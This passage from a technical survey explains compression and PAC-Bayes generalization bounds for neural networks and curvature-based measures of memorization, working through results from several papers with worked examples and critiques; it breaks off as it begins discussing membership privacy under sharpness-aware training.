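Take a classifier that someone fixed before collecting any data. On $n$ random examples, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its measured one by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Training is different because it picks the classifier after seeing the examples, and may pick one that fits them by luck. But if $k$ bits are enough to describe the result, there were at most $2^k$ candidates. The probability that *any* of them fits that much better by luck is at most $2^k e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

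$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses this classical result to introduce its own bounds. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains the result with Occam's principle that a short hypothesis that fits the observed labels is unlikely to generalize poorly.

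With 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, a 10,000-bit description limits the gap to 0.26, or 26 percentage points. A set of random CIFAR-10 labels contains 166,000 bits, which gives a bound of 1.07, but the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound stops being informative at about 144,000 bits, or just under 3 bits per training image.

The code must be fixed before seeing the training data. Otherwise one could give the one-bit name "1" to whatever network came out of training, and the formula would limit that network's gap to less than a percentage point even if it had memorized every label. The code may refer to the architecture and the random starting weights, because neither depends on the training data.

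Ordinary rounding does not bring a network's description anywhere near 144,000 bits. At 4 bits each, the 7.8 million weights of Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network take 31 million bits. Even at one bit each, the description would be 54 times too long. So a network can tolerate very coarse rounding of every weight and still not qualify for any guarantee. To qualify, it needs a description that uses almost no bits for most of the weights.

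### How weight noise enters the bound

PAC-Bayes bounds make this possible by describing a noisy network instead of an exact one. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They use two probability distributions over the weights. Someone fixes the first, $P$, before seeing the data, for example as normal noise around the random starting weights. The second, $Q$, is normal noise around the trained weights. A common form of the bound is

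$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\mathcal{D}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_S] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and takes the place of the description length. For a single weight with starting value $w_0$ and trained value $w$, it is

$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{s} + \frac{s^2 + (w-w_0)^2}{2\lambda^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

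where $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of $P$ and $s$ is the amount of noise that the trained weight receives. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a weight that training left where it was. With noise of 1/8 it contributes 2.3 bits, and with noise of 1/1024 it contributes 9.3. The difference is 7 bits, the same as for rounding. But if the network still works with noise as broad as $P$ itself, the weight contributes nothing, which rounding could not achieve.

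The first term on the right of the bound, $\mathbb{E}_Q[L_S]$, is the average training error under weight noise, which is a point on the network's sensitivity curve. More noise raises this term and lowers the divergence. A network that keeps its training accuracy under heavy noise can therefore have a low bound. The curve alone does not determine the bound, though, because the divergence also depends on how far training moved the weights.

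The guarantee covers the noisy network, so it applies to the original only if noise barely changes its performance on new data as well.

### The first useful numbers

An early method by Langford and Caruana measured how far each weight could move on its own before training error rose by about one percentage point, then used those distances to set the noise. Dziugaite and Roy point out that this doesn't work in large networks, where most weights have a negligible effect by themselves. The network still fails when they all change together.

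They instead ran a second round of training that adjusted every weight, and a separate noise level for each, to minimize the bound. The networks had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in 55,000 MNIST images. The table compares two networks of the same design, each with 600 hidden units and about 470,000 weights.

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.1% | 0.7% |
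| Test error | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error with noise | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Divergence from $P$, in bits | 7,400 | 290,000 |
| Upper bound on test error with noise | 16.1% | over 100% |

For the network with true labels, the divergence is 0.016 bits per weight. Five other networks trained on true labels, with up to 2.4 million weights, had bounds between 17% and 22%. According to Dziugaite and Roy, these were the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. A held-out test set still gives a much tighter bound of about 3%.

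The random-label column fits the idea that memorized labels need precise weights, but 290,000 bits is a poor measure of what the network memorized. With only two classes, 55,000 random labels hold at most 55,000 bits, so the description the method found is more than five times as long as the labels require. The second round of training also changed the random-label network's weights considerably, so the figure describes a rather different network from the original.

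### When later layers dampen noise

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018), robustness inside the network makes compression possible. Arora and colleagues added noise to the input of one layer of a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was a tenth the length of that input, and its effect shrank rapidly in the layers above.

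A unit with 100 incoming weights, all equal to 1, shows how this can happen. If every input is 1, the output is 100. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each input changes the output by about 10, a tenth of the signal. If 55 inputs are 1 and 45 are −1, the output is only 10, and the same noise is as large as the signal. Arora and colleagues measure this alignment between a layer's weights and its inputs with the layer cushion, the largest $\mu$ for which

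$$\mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|x\| \le \|Ax\|$$

for every training example, where $A$ is the layer's weight matrix, $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $x$ is the layer's input. In the example, the first input alone would allow a cushion of 1 and the second a cushion of 0.1.

Their compression method replaces each weight matrix with a shorter list of numbers, in two steps:

1. Generate random matrices of +1s and −1s before looking at the training data. For each one, multiply its entries by the corresponding weights, add up the products and store the total.
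2. Rebuild the weight matrix by multiplying each random matrix by its stored total and averaging the results.

The errors in the rebuilt matrix behave like random noise. If the later layers dampen noise, a short list is accurate enough. The length of the list is roughly proportional to $1/\mu^2$, so a cushion ten times smaller requires a list about a hundred times longer.

The savings varied widely between layers. The twelfth layer had 2.4 million weights but needed only about 23,000 numbers. The sixth had 590,000 weights but would have needed 3.5 million numbers, about 70 times the number of training images, so the method would not have compressed it. These estimates also leave out constants and logarithmic factors. They help explain which layers contain redundancy, but they do not give an informative limit on the test error.

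Arora and colleagues also trained two copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to 100% training accuracy, one on true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The true-label network reached 77.2% accuracy on held-out images, and the shuffled-label network reached 9.9%. The true-label network also had larger layer cushions. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks trained on shuffled labels are more sensitive to activation noise, though the comparison covers only two networks.

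The theorem bounds the error of the compressed network, not that of the original trained network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) provides a framework that extends the bounds to the original network.

### Bounds at the scale of ImageNet

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied standard engineering tools to MobileNet, a compact image classifier. They pruned two thirds of its weights, rounded the rest to a small set of shared values, and added as much noise as they could while preserving accuracy. Pruning, rounding and efficient storage reduced the network from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. Accounting for its tolerance to noise reduced its effective size to 350 KiB, so weight noise contributed much less to the compression than the other steps.

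At that size, the simple PAC-Bayes formula would still have given a limit above 100%. With a tighter version, they proved that the test error was below 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Lotfi and colleagues reached much shorter descriptions by changing how the network trains. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is now a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only $w$, and also learns which values to round it to. The description then needs only the rounded list, because anyone can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from the same random seed.

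| Data | Network that the bound covers | Description (bits) | Upper bound on test error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes (Dziugaite and Roy) | Retrained, with weight noise | 7,400 | 16% | 50% |
| MNIST (Zhou and colleagues) | Pruned and rounded, with weight noise | 51,000 | 46% | 90% |
| MNIST (Lotfi and colleagues) | Trained through a short list, rounded | 3,000 | 12% | 90% |
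| ImageNet (Zhou and colleagues) | Pruned and rounded, with weight noise | 2.9 million | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (Lotfi and colleagues) | Trained through a short list, rounded | 370,000 | about 94% | 99.9% |

The fourfold improvement on MNIST came from a better way of describing networks, and Lotfi and colleagues' bounds do not use weight noise. The last row also shows how heavy compression hurts accuracy. For 370,000 bits and 1.2 million images, the simple formula limits the gap to about 33 points, so most of the 94% must come from mistakes that the compressed network makes on its training images.

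On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues' error bound was 58.2% with true labels. With shuffled labels it was 100% however long they made the list, because short lists could not fit the labels and lists long enough to fit them took more bits than the training data.

They also report much lower bounds of 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet, using part of the training data to choose the distribution $P$ and the rest to calculate the bound. But they found that almost all the learning happens in the first part, and that the calculation reduces to measuring error on held-out data, which anyone with trustworthy held-out data can do without a compression bound.

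Lotfi and colleagues note that these bounds favor networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually generalize better. Ranking models by these bounds could therefore be misleading.

### Rounding tolerance in language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network's tolerance to rounding reflects a deeper property, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Among weight settings near the trained ones, the volume of those that raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

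With two weights and a rise in loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If only the first weight matters and the rise is $w_1^2$, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A rise of $100w_1^2$ makes the strip ten times narrower but leaves the exponent at 1/2. In these examples, the coefficient depends on how many directions affect the loss, not on how steeply the loss rises along them. Sharpness, by contrast, would be 100 times as high in the third example as in the second.

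Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a network with $d$ weights needs about

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits per weight to keep the rise in loss below $\epsilon$. They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they reduced the number of values that a weight could take until the loss rose by 0.5. The number of values at that point increased almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over a large part of training. Straight lines accounted for about 98% of the variation among the checkpoints included in the fits, for models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

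The fit is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of *bits*, which is the logarithm of the number of values, and it applies to small rises in loss, but a rise of 0.5 is not small. The points on each line also come from a single training run. Rounding sensitivity and the estimated coefficient both tended to rise during training, so they could correlate closely even if neither explains the other.

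Results were similar for noise proportional to the weights, and networks with higher coefficients generally tolerated less of it. The pattern was less clear for noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size during training. The estimates are uncertain because their values depend on the settings of the sampling method. They are also slow to compute, and a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor.

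For an auditor, the direction of the trend matters more than how linear it is. Later checkpoints were more fragile under rounding, but language models normally get better at predicting new text during training. An auditor who treated fragility as a sign of poor generalization would therefore tend to prefer the less capable checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues did not measure how much of the increase in fragility came from memorized text.

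### A guarantee for flat transformers

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) asked what flatness would guarantee for small Transformers that learn functions of a string of bits. Each function combines several parity checks, which test whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of positions is even. They built a Transformer by hand that computes such a function, and calculated its sharpness and the size of its weights. They assumed that training finds a network that fits the data perfectly, is no sharper than theirs, and has weights no larger. Under that assumption, a PAC-Bayes bound for the hand-built network also applies to the trained one.

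The sharpness part of the bound grows with the number of parity checks and with the cube of the number of positions in each check. In one example with 20-bit strings and ten checks of two positions each, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, provided one term is measured instead of derived. When every term is derived, it becomes informative only at about 2 billion examples, although there are only about a million different 20-bit strings.

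Training does not guarantee that the assumption about size and sharpness holds. In the paper's experiments, the trained networks satisfied it, with both quantities about a hundred times lower than in the hand-built network. If a trained network were sharper than the hand-built one, the theorem would not apply to it, but the network could still generalize well.

### Measuring compression during training

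Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure compression without describing the weights. They divide the training data into blocks, train on the first block, and count the bits needed to encode the second block's labels using the network's predictions. They then train on both blocks, encode the third, and so on. The regret is the total number of bits minus the number needed to encode the same labels with the final network. Across 540 CIFAR-10 networks, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap.

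This correlation is much stronger than those for sharpness because the total measures how well earlier versions of the network predicted unseen examples. Each block is new to the network that encodes it. Calculating the total requires the training data and repeated training, so an auditor who has only the finished weights can't do it.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights. They acknowledge that the condition can fail under strong memorization, when the weights almost completely determine the training labels.

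A further theorem is meant to turn the regret into a limit on test errors, but for deterministic training the limit always equals the number of test examples. This happens because the formula includes the information needed to identify the training examples. With two training and two test examples, there are six ways to choose the training pair. If a classifier is wrong on exactly two of the four, the chance that both end up in the test set is 1 in 6. At 95% confidence, the theorem excludes only outcomes with a probability below 1 in 240, so it cannot rule out errors on both test examples. The limit is equally uninformative for larger sets, so the evidence for using regret is the correlation.

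### Why fragility does not prove a large gap

All these theorems imply that a network with a short description has a small gap. The contrapositive, which applies to memorization, is that a network with a large gap has no short description. A network that fits random CIFAR-10 labels has a gap of about 90 points. For any code fixed in advance, the probability is at least 95% that every such network's description is at least about 117,000 bits long.

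A network with no *known* short description can still have a small gap. When a network fails under slight noise, an auditor learns that one way of shortening its description does not work, but another way might. Suppose a short program generates all of a network's weights to 20 decimal places, and changing the tenth decimal place of any weight ruins the network. Noise and rounding would both destroy the network, but the program is still a short description, so the bound guarantees a small gap if the code allows for such programs. Less contrived examples include the rescaled weights (10, 0.1) and the arithmetic networks of Fan and colleagues, which became sharper as they learned the rule.

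Zhou and colleagues did prove a result about averages in the other direction. If a training procedure tends to overfit, the networks it produces must on average carry a lot of information about their training sets. Applying this result to a single network would require knowing what the same procedure does on many other training sets.

In their experiment, they pruned 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels. Even a network trained on completely random labels could lose half its weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy, so a test that stopped at 50% pruning would have missed that it had memorized the entire training set. Networks trained with more random labels lost accuracy faster only under heavier pruning.

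Robustness must be very strong to prove that a network's generalization gap is small. A network may be more robust than every comparison model and still have a description millions of bits too long for any theorem to guarantee a small gap. Its robustness can still be useful evidence if experiments support it.

### Leaked questions and shortcuts

The bounds assume that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones. Language models' training data does not fit this assumption well, because web pages copy and quote one another. Even where the assumption holds, the bounds limit only the average error over the whole source.

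Suppose a model trains on a million examples, 1,000 of them leaked benchmark questions. It answers every leaked question correctly from memory but would get every new question of that kind wrong. If such questions are equally rare in the data source, this adds only 0.1 points to the overall gap between training and test accuracy. A proof that the gap is below 10 points would be correct, but the benchmark score would still be worthless as a measure of how the model does on new questions. For the bound to be informative about the 1,000 questions alone, the model's description would have to be shorter than about 2,900 bits. A language model can't be described that briefly unless the description can build on a model that never saw the questions.

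The bound tends to be tighter for shortcuts than for most rules, because shortcuts are often very simple. Suppose 50 bits can describe the position rule that Geirhos and colleagues' network used to tell stars from moons, and the training set has 1,000 pictures. Then, with 95% confidence, the gap between training and test accuracy is at most 14 points. This guarantee holds for new pictures with the same arrangement, but accuracy falls to chance once each shape is equally likely to appear in any corner.

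## Curvature at one memorized example and curvature averaged over all data

A network whose average error is below some limit can still have memorized any small group of examples, so some researchers have measured curvature at one example at a time. Most of them compare their results with Feldman's leave-one-out score, which is high when a network gets a training example right only because it trained on it. Curvature at single examples tends to rise with this score. But averaging curvature over a whole dataset can reverse the pattern, making the weight directions a network uses for memorized examples look flat.

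### Moving the image instead of the weights

Suppose one of the many dog photographs in a training set is mislabeled "cat". To fit that label, the network has to classify this photograph as a cat and very similar ones as dogs. Its loss on the mislabeled photograph is low but rises steeply if the pixels change a little. A typical dog photograph is similar to others with the same label, so small changes to its pixels have little effect on the loss.

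Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used this idea to score training images. They took the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and estimated the sum of its squared eigenvalues, up to a constant factor:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L_t(x+hv_i)-\nabla_x L_t(x)\big\|^2.$$

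Here $L_t$ is the loss after $t$ passes through the training data, and $\nabla_x$ gives its slope with respect to each pixel value. Each $v_i$ is a random list of +1s and −1s. With $h = 0.001$, the test moves every pixel value by a thousandth of its range. If the loss is sharply curved, its slopes change a lot over this distance. Garg and colleagues averaged over ten random lists and all $T$ passes.

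This test measures sensitivity to the input, and the result may not hold for sensitivity to the weights. For a model with output $wx$ and half the squared error as its loss, the curvature is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight. Models with weights of 1 and 10 therefore differ a hundredfold in input curvature but have the same weight curvature on any given input.

Input curvature avoids the reparameterization objection because it depends only on the function the network computes. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and both give an input curvature of 1, but the second network is about 50 times as sensitive to weight noise of a fixed size. Input curvature therefore cannot predict how a network will respond to weight noise. Maini and colleagues deleted units, which is closer to a weight test, and mislabeled images were again easier to disrupt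 than correctly labeled ones.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

Garg and colleagues trained a single network on each dataset and compared its curvature scores with the leave-one-out scores that Feldman and Zhang had estimated from thousands of networks. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean they are proportional.

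Cosine similarity makes the match look closer than it is, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity. For long lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity is about 0.75. The real scores are less evenly spread, which lowers this baseline, but it is still well above zero. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe the dataset as a whole and do not give a correlation for individual images.

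Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) provide a better check in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*. They found a rank correlation between input curvature and leave-one-out scores of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on CIFAR-100. A simpler measure, the network's confidence in the correct label averaged over training, correlated more strongly with the scores, at −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. These correlations are negative because networks are less confident about the images they have to memorize. On CIFAR-100, curvature also took about 30 times as long to compute as confidence.

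Measuring memorization may not require second derivatives. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues added up the gradients of the loss with respect to the input over the course of training. This was about 140 times faster than computing input curvature, and the results correlated highly with leave-one-out scores. They started from the observation that networks learn heavily memorized examples later than others. Input curvature may work largely because it also identifies the examples a network learns late.

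Garg and colleagues also tested whether curvature could identify images they had deliberately mislabeled. The table gives the chance that a random mislabeled image has a higher score than a random correctly labeled one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Data | Share mislabeled | Input curvature | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 84.2% |
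| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 83.4% |

Curvature was clearly better than confidence on CIFAR-10 but hardly better on CIFAR-100 with 10% of labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, a method based on how soon the network forgets an image during further training beat both curvature and confidence, with 94.8% and 91.0%.

Curvature also revealed a kind of memorization that the leave-one-out scores had missed. Among the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". To fit both labels, a network has to change its answer between two nearly identical images. Duplicates with the same label don't create this conflict, and they did not stand out by curvature.

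### A theorem about input curvature

The case for input curvature also rests on a theorem. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, proved that, with high probability and under certain assumptions,

$$|\mathrm{mem}_i| \le \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Curv}_{\text{without}}(i)\big] + c_1.$$

Here $\mathrm{mem}_i$ is the leave-one-out score of example $i$, $L$ is the largest possible loss, and the curvature is measured at example $i$ in networks that did *not* train on it. The last term, $c_1$, is the same for every example.

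The inequality guarantees that an example with low curvature has a low leave-one-out score only if $c_1$ is small. One part of $c_1$ is $(4m-1)\gamma/L$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma$ limits the difference between the training loss and the loss on new data, and $L$ is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 training examples, this part alone exceeds 1 unless $\gamma$ is below about five millionths of $L$. Real image classifiers have far larger gaps, so the theorem doesn't constrain their leave-one-out scores, which can never exceed 1 anyway.

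The supporting experiment is more informative than the bound, though it does not test single images. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-100 and another 100 trained on subsets of ImageNet. They sorted the training images into 50 groups by leave-one-out score and plotted each group's average score against the highest curvature in the group. The points lay close to a straight line, except at the extremes. But a group's maximum is a poor guide to the curvature of its other images, and it tends to be higher in larger groups. Each network was also trained on 70% of the images, so most of the measurements for an image came from networks that had seen it, whereas the theorem concerns networks that had not.

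High curvature may not be specific to memorization. Bathula's *On the Geometry of Memorization* found large second-order variation in networks' internal features both for random labels and for structured labels that varied rapidly. The variation was smooth and spread out for structured labels, but formed sparse, high spikes for random ones. Where the variation occurred therefore distinguished the two cases better than how much there was.

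### What an auditor would see in a finished network

Garg and colleagues averaged curvature over training because curvature at the training images first rises and then falls. Like sharpness in the weights, it falls as the network grows more confident. On CIFAR-100, scores from an earlier method that used one chosen direction at the end of training had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with leave-one-out scores. Using a single direction could explain part of the low similarity. An auditor who has only the finished weights cannot average over training.

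Curvature kept rising throughout training for images the network had never trained on. They differ from training images because training does not raise the network's confidence in their labels in the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, Garg and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone with access to the weights could use this difference to identify training images. They also found that the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images had higher curvature than the average training image at every stage of training.

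Training on an image eventually lowers its curvature, but among training images, the memorized ones have the highest curvature. An intermediate value could therefore come from a memorized training image or from an ordinary image that the network has never seen. To interpret that value, an auditor would need to know the image's curvature in a network that did not train on it.

Work on image generators also found that curvature averaged over many images worked better than curvature at one. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures. Memorization here means generating near-copies of training images. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to any other. They trained generators on 128 to 10,240 images and tracked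 input curvature on training and held-out images.

Training curvature was rising before the generators began to copy. In the experiments on photographs of faces, copying increased sharply at about the point where training and held-out curvature separated. On ImageNet, the held-out loss fell throughout training, so it did not reveal the copying. The separation in curvature could therefore be a useful warning sign of copying, although measuring it requires held-out images. But once a generator was copying heavily, the curvature at a training image did not predict how often the generator reproduced that image.

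### How averaging reverses the pattern

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, moved from measuring curvature with respect to inputs at single examples to measuring it with respect to weights across whole datasets. They argue that the directions in which the loss is sharp differ from one memorized example to the next, so each looks flat when curvature is averaged over many examples, while directions that many examples share remain curved.

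Suppose a network has memorized ten of its 100 training examples. All 100 depend on a shared mechanism, and the curvature in that mechanism's direction is 1 for each example. Each memorized example also depends on its own private direction, in which the curvature is 20 for that example and 0 for the other 99.

| Direction | Curvature at one memorized example | Curvature at one ordinary example | Average over all 100 examples |
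|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| That example's private direction | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |

The private direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one at the memorized example, but only a fifth as sharp when curvature is averaged over all data. Merullo and colleagues write that such directions largely cancel out, but it would be more accurate to say that averaging dilutes them, because the curvatures they use are never negative and so cannot cancel.

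The reversal does not always happen. If all ten memorized examples used the same direction, that direction's average curvature would be 2, twice that of the shared mechanism. A private direction would also have a higher average curvature than the shared mechanism if its curvature at its own memorized example were above 100.

In this example, if the 11 directions are perpendicular, the largest eigenvalue of the average Hessian is 1 whether or not the network has memorized anything, so worst-case sharpness would miss the memorization. The trace rises from 1 to 3, so random weight noise would raise the average loss three times as much as it would without memorization. The same noise would raise the loss on each memorized example 21 times as much as the loss on an ordinary one, so measuring individual examples would reveal far more than either whole-model score.

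Real networks may not fit this pattern so neatly. Merullo and colleagues rely partly on studies by Garg and Ravikumar for the claim that single memorized examples are sharp. They acknowledge that those studies measured curvature with respect to the inputs rather than the weights, but consider the difference unimportant for their argument. It matters for an auditor who plans to perturb the weights, because sharp curvature in the inputs does not guarantee sharp curvature in the weights.

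### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

To find the flat directions, Merullo and colleagues needed the curvature of matrices with millions of weights. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. They instead used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which for a matrix of this size needs only two matrices with a million entries each.

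Let $a$ be the list of activations entering a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ the list of slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The slope with respect to the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is then $g_i a_j$. The Fisher matrix, which serves as the measure of curvature, averages products of two such slopes. K-FAC replaces the average of each product with a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\, g_k a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l] = G_{ik}A_{jl}.$$

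This treats the slopes and the activations as if they varied independently. The edit then takes five steps:

1. Run a sample of training data through the network, about 20 million tokens for the language models, and record $a$ and $g$. Drawing the target outputs from the network's own predictions makes labels unnecessary.
2. Average the results to get $A$ and $G$. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$.
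3. Write the weight matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. The curvature in the direction of each component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.
5. Add the remaining components back together to get the edited matrix.

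For instance, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for $G$ and 2 and 1 for $A$, the four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. To preserve at least 60% of that total, the edit keeps the first two components and removes the others.

This is a form of pruning that removes combinations of weights instead of individual ones. Rescaling whole layers multiplies every $\lambda_i\mu_j$ in a matrix by the same factor, so the edit keeps the same components.

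Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether activations for memorized text were stronger along the flat directions. In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, activations were 23.1% stronger for memorized text than for other text along the flattest half of the directions, and 26% stronger for other text along the sharpest tenth. This fits the explanation but only indirectly supports it, because the researchers measured activations, not how much the loss on a passage depends on each direction.

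### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on two sets of passages that the model could recite. For the first set, they gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. For the second, the model had to produce the last eight tokens of historical quotations. The researchers compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove, and with a method that needs no data. That method uses singular value decomposition to split a matrix into components by size, then removes the smallest ones.

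| Version of the 7B model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%, so it made the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general, but it reduced recitation far more.

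However, the exact-match test exaggerates the contrast, because a modest loss of accuracy on each token could produce results like these. If each token independently had a 93% chance of staying correct, only 3% of 48-token passages would stay entirely correct. With an 80% chance per token, 17% of eight-token endings would.

Removing the smallest components did about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model, which weakens the case that curvature itself made the difference. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components may happen to line up with directions of high curvature, but they did not test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on a 1-billion-weight model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for removing the smallest components.

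An image classifier provides cleaner evidence because each image needs only one answer. Merullo and colleagues trained a Transformer on ImageNet with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. Before the edit, the model gave 81.6% of those images their wrong labels and 10.5% their true ones. Afterward, it gave 3.5% their wrong labels and 66.5% their true ones. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing the smallest components recovered the true labels for 58.9% of the mislabeled images. As in Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments, the network had learned more of the general rule than its answers showed before the edit.

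Computing curvature for the edit requires no labels, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized data to decide which layers to edit and how strongly. For the 7B model, they chose three of its 32 layers and kept 60% of the curvature. Goodfire, the company behind the research, says the same in its plain-language account, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, and expects that future versions could do without such data. For now, an auditor could not run the edit on an unfamiliar model and assume that whatever the model stops doing was memorized.

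The edit also may not erase the memorized text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit damaged some abilities other than recitation. The table shows how much of the original 7B model's accuracy remained on different kinds of tasks.

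| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model followed exactly the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. It then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

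Arithmetic might suffer because the model has memorized many sums, or because it uses a precise general procedure that few other tasks need. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which. Average curvature does not distinguish the two, because it depends on both how many examples use a direction and how much each relies on it. In the case with 100 training examples, a general skill that only one of them used could also have an average curvature of 0.2. Removing flat directions would destroy that skill along with the memorized answers.

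So an ability that is destroyed by a small change to the weights may be memorized, or it may be general but rarely used. An auditor can often tell which by testing the unchanged model on new cases. If the model can add pairs of numbers it has never seen, it has learned more than a list of sums, even if its addition is fragile. For text recitation, there may be no comparable new cases. The evidence also has a limit, because it comes from an edit that targets flat directions. Quantization by plain rounding does not target them, so its effect on recitation needs separate tests.

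### Training for flatness can expose the training data

If flat networks had memorized less, training for flatness should make it harder to tell whether a given example was in the training data, a task called membership inference. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training with SAM, which lowers the loss at nearby weights as well as at the current ones.

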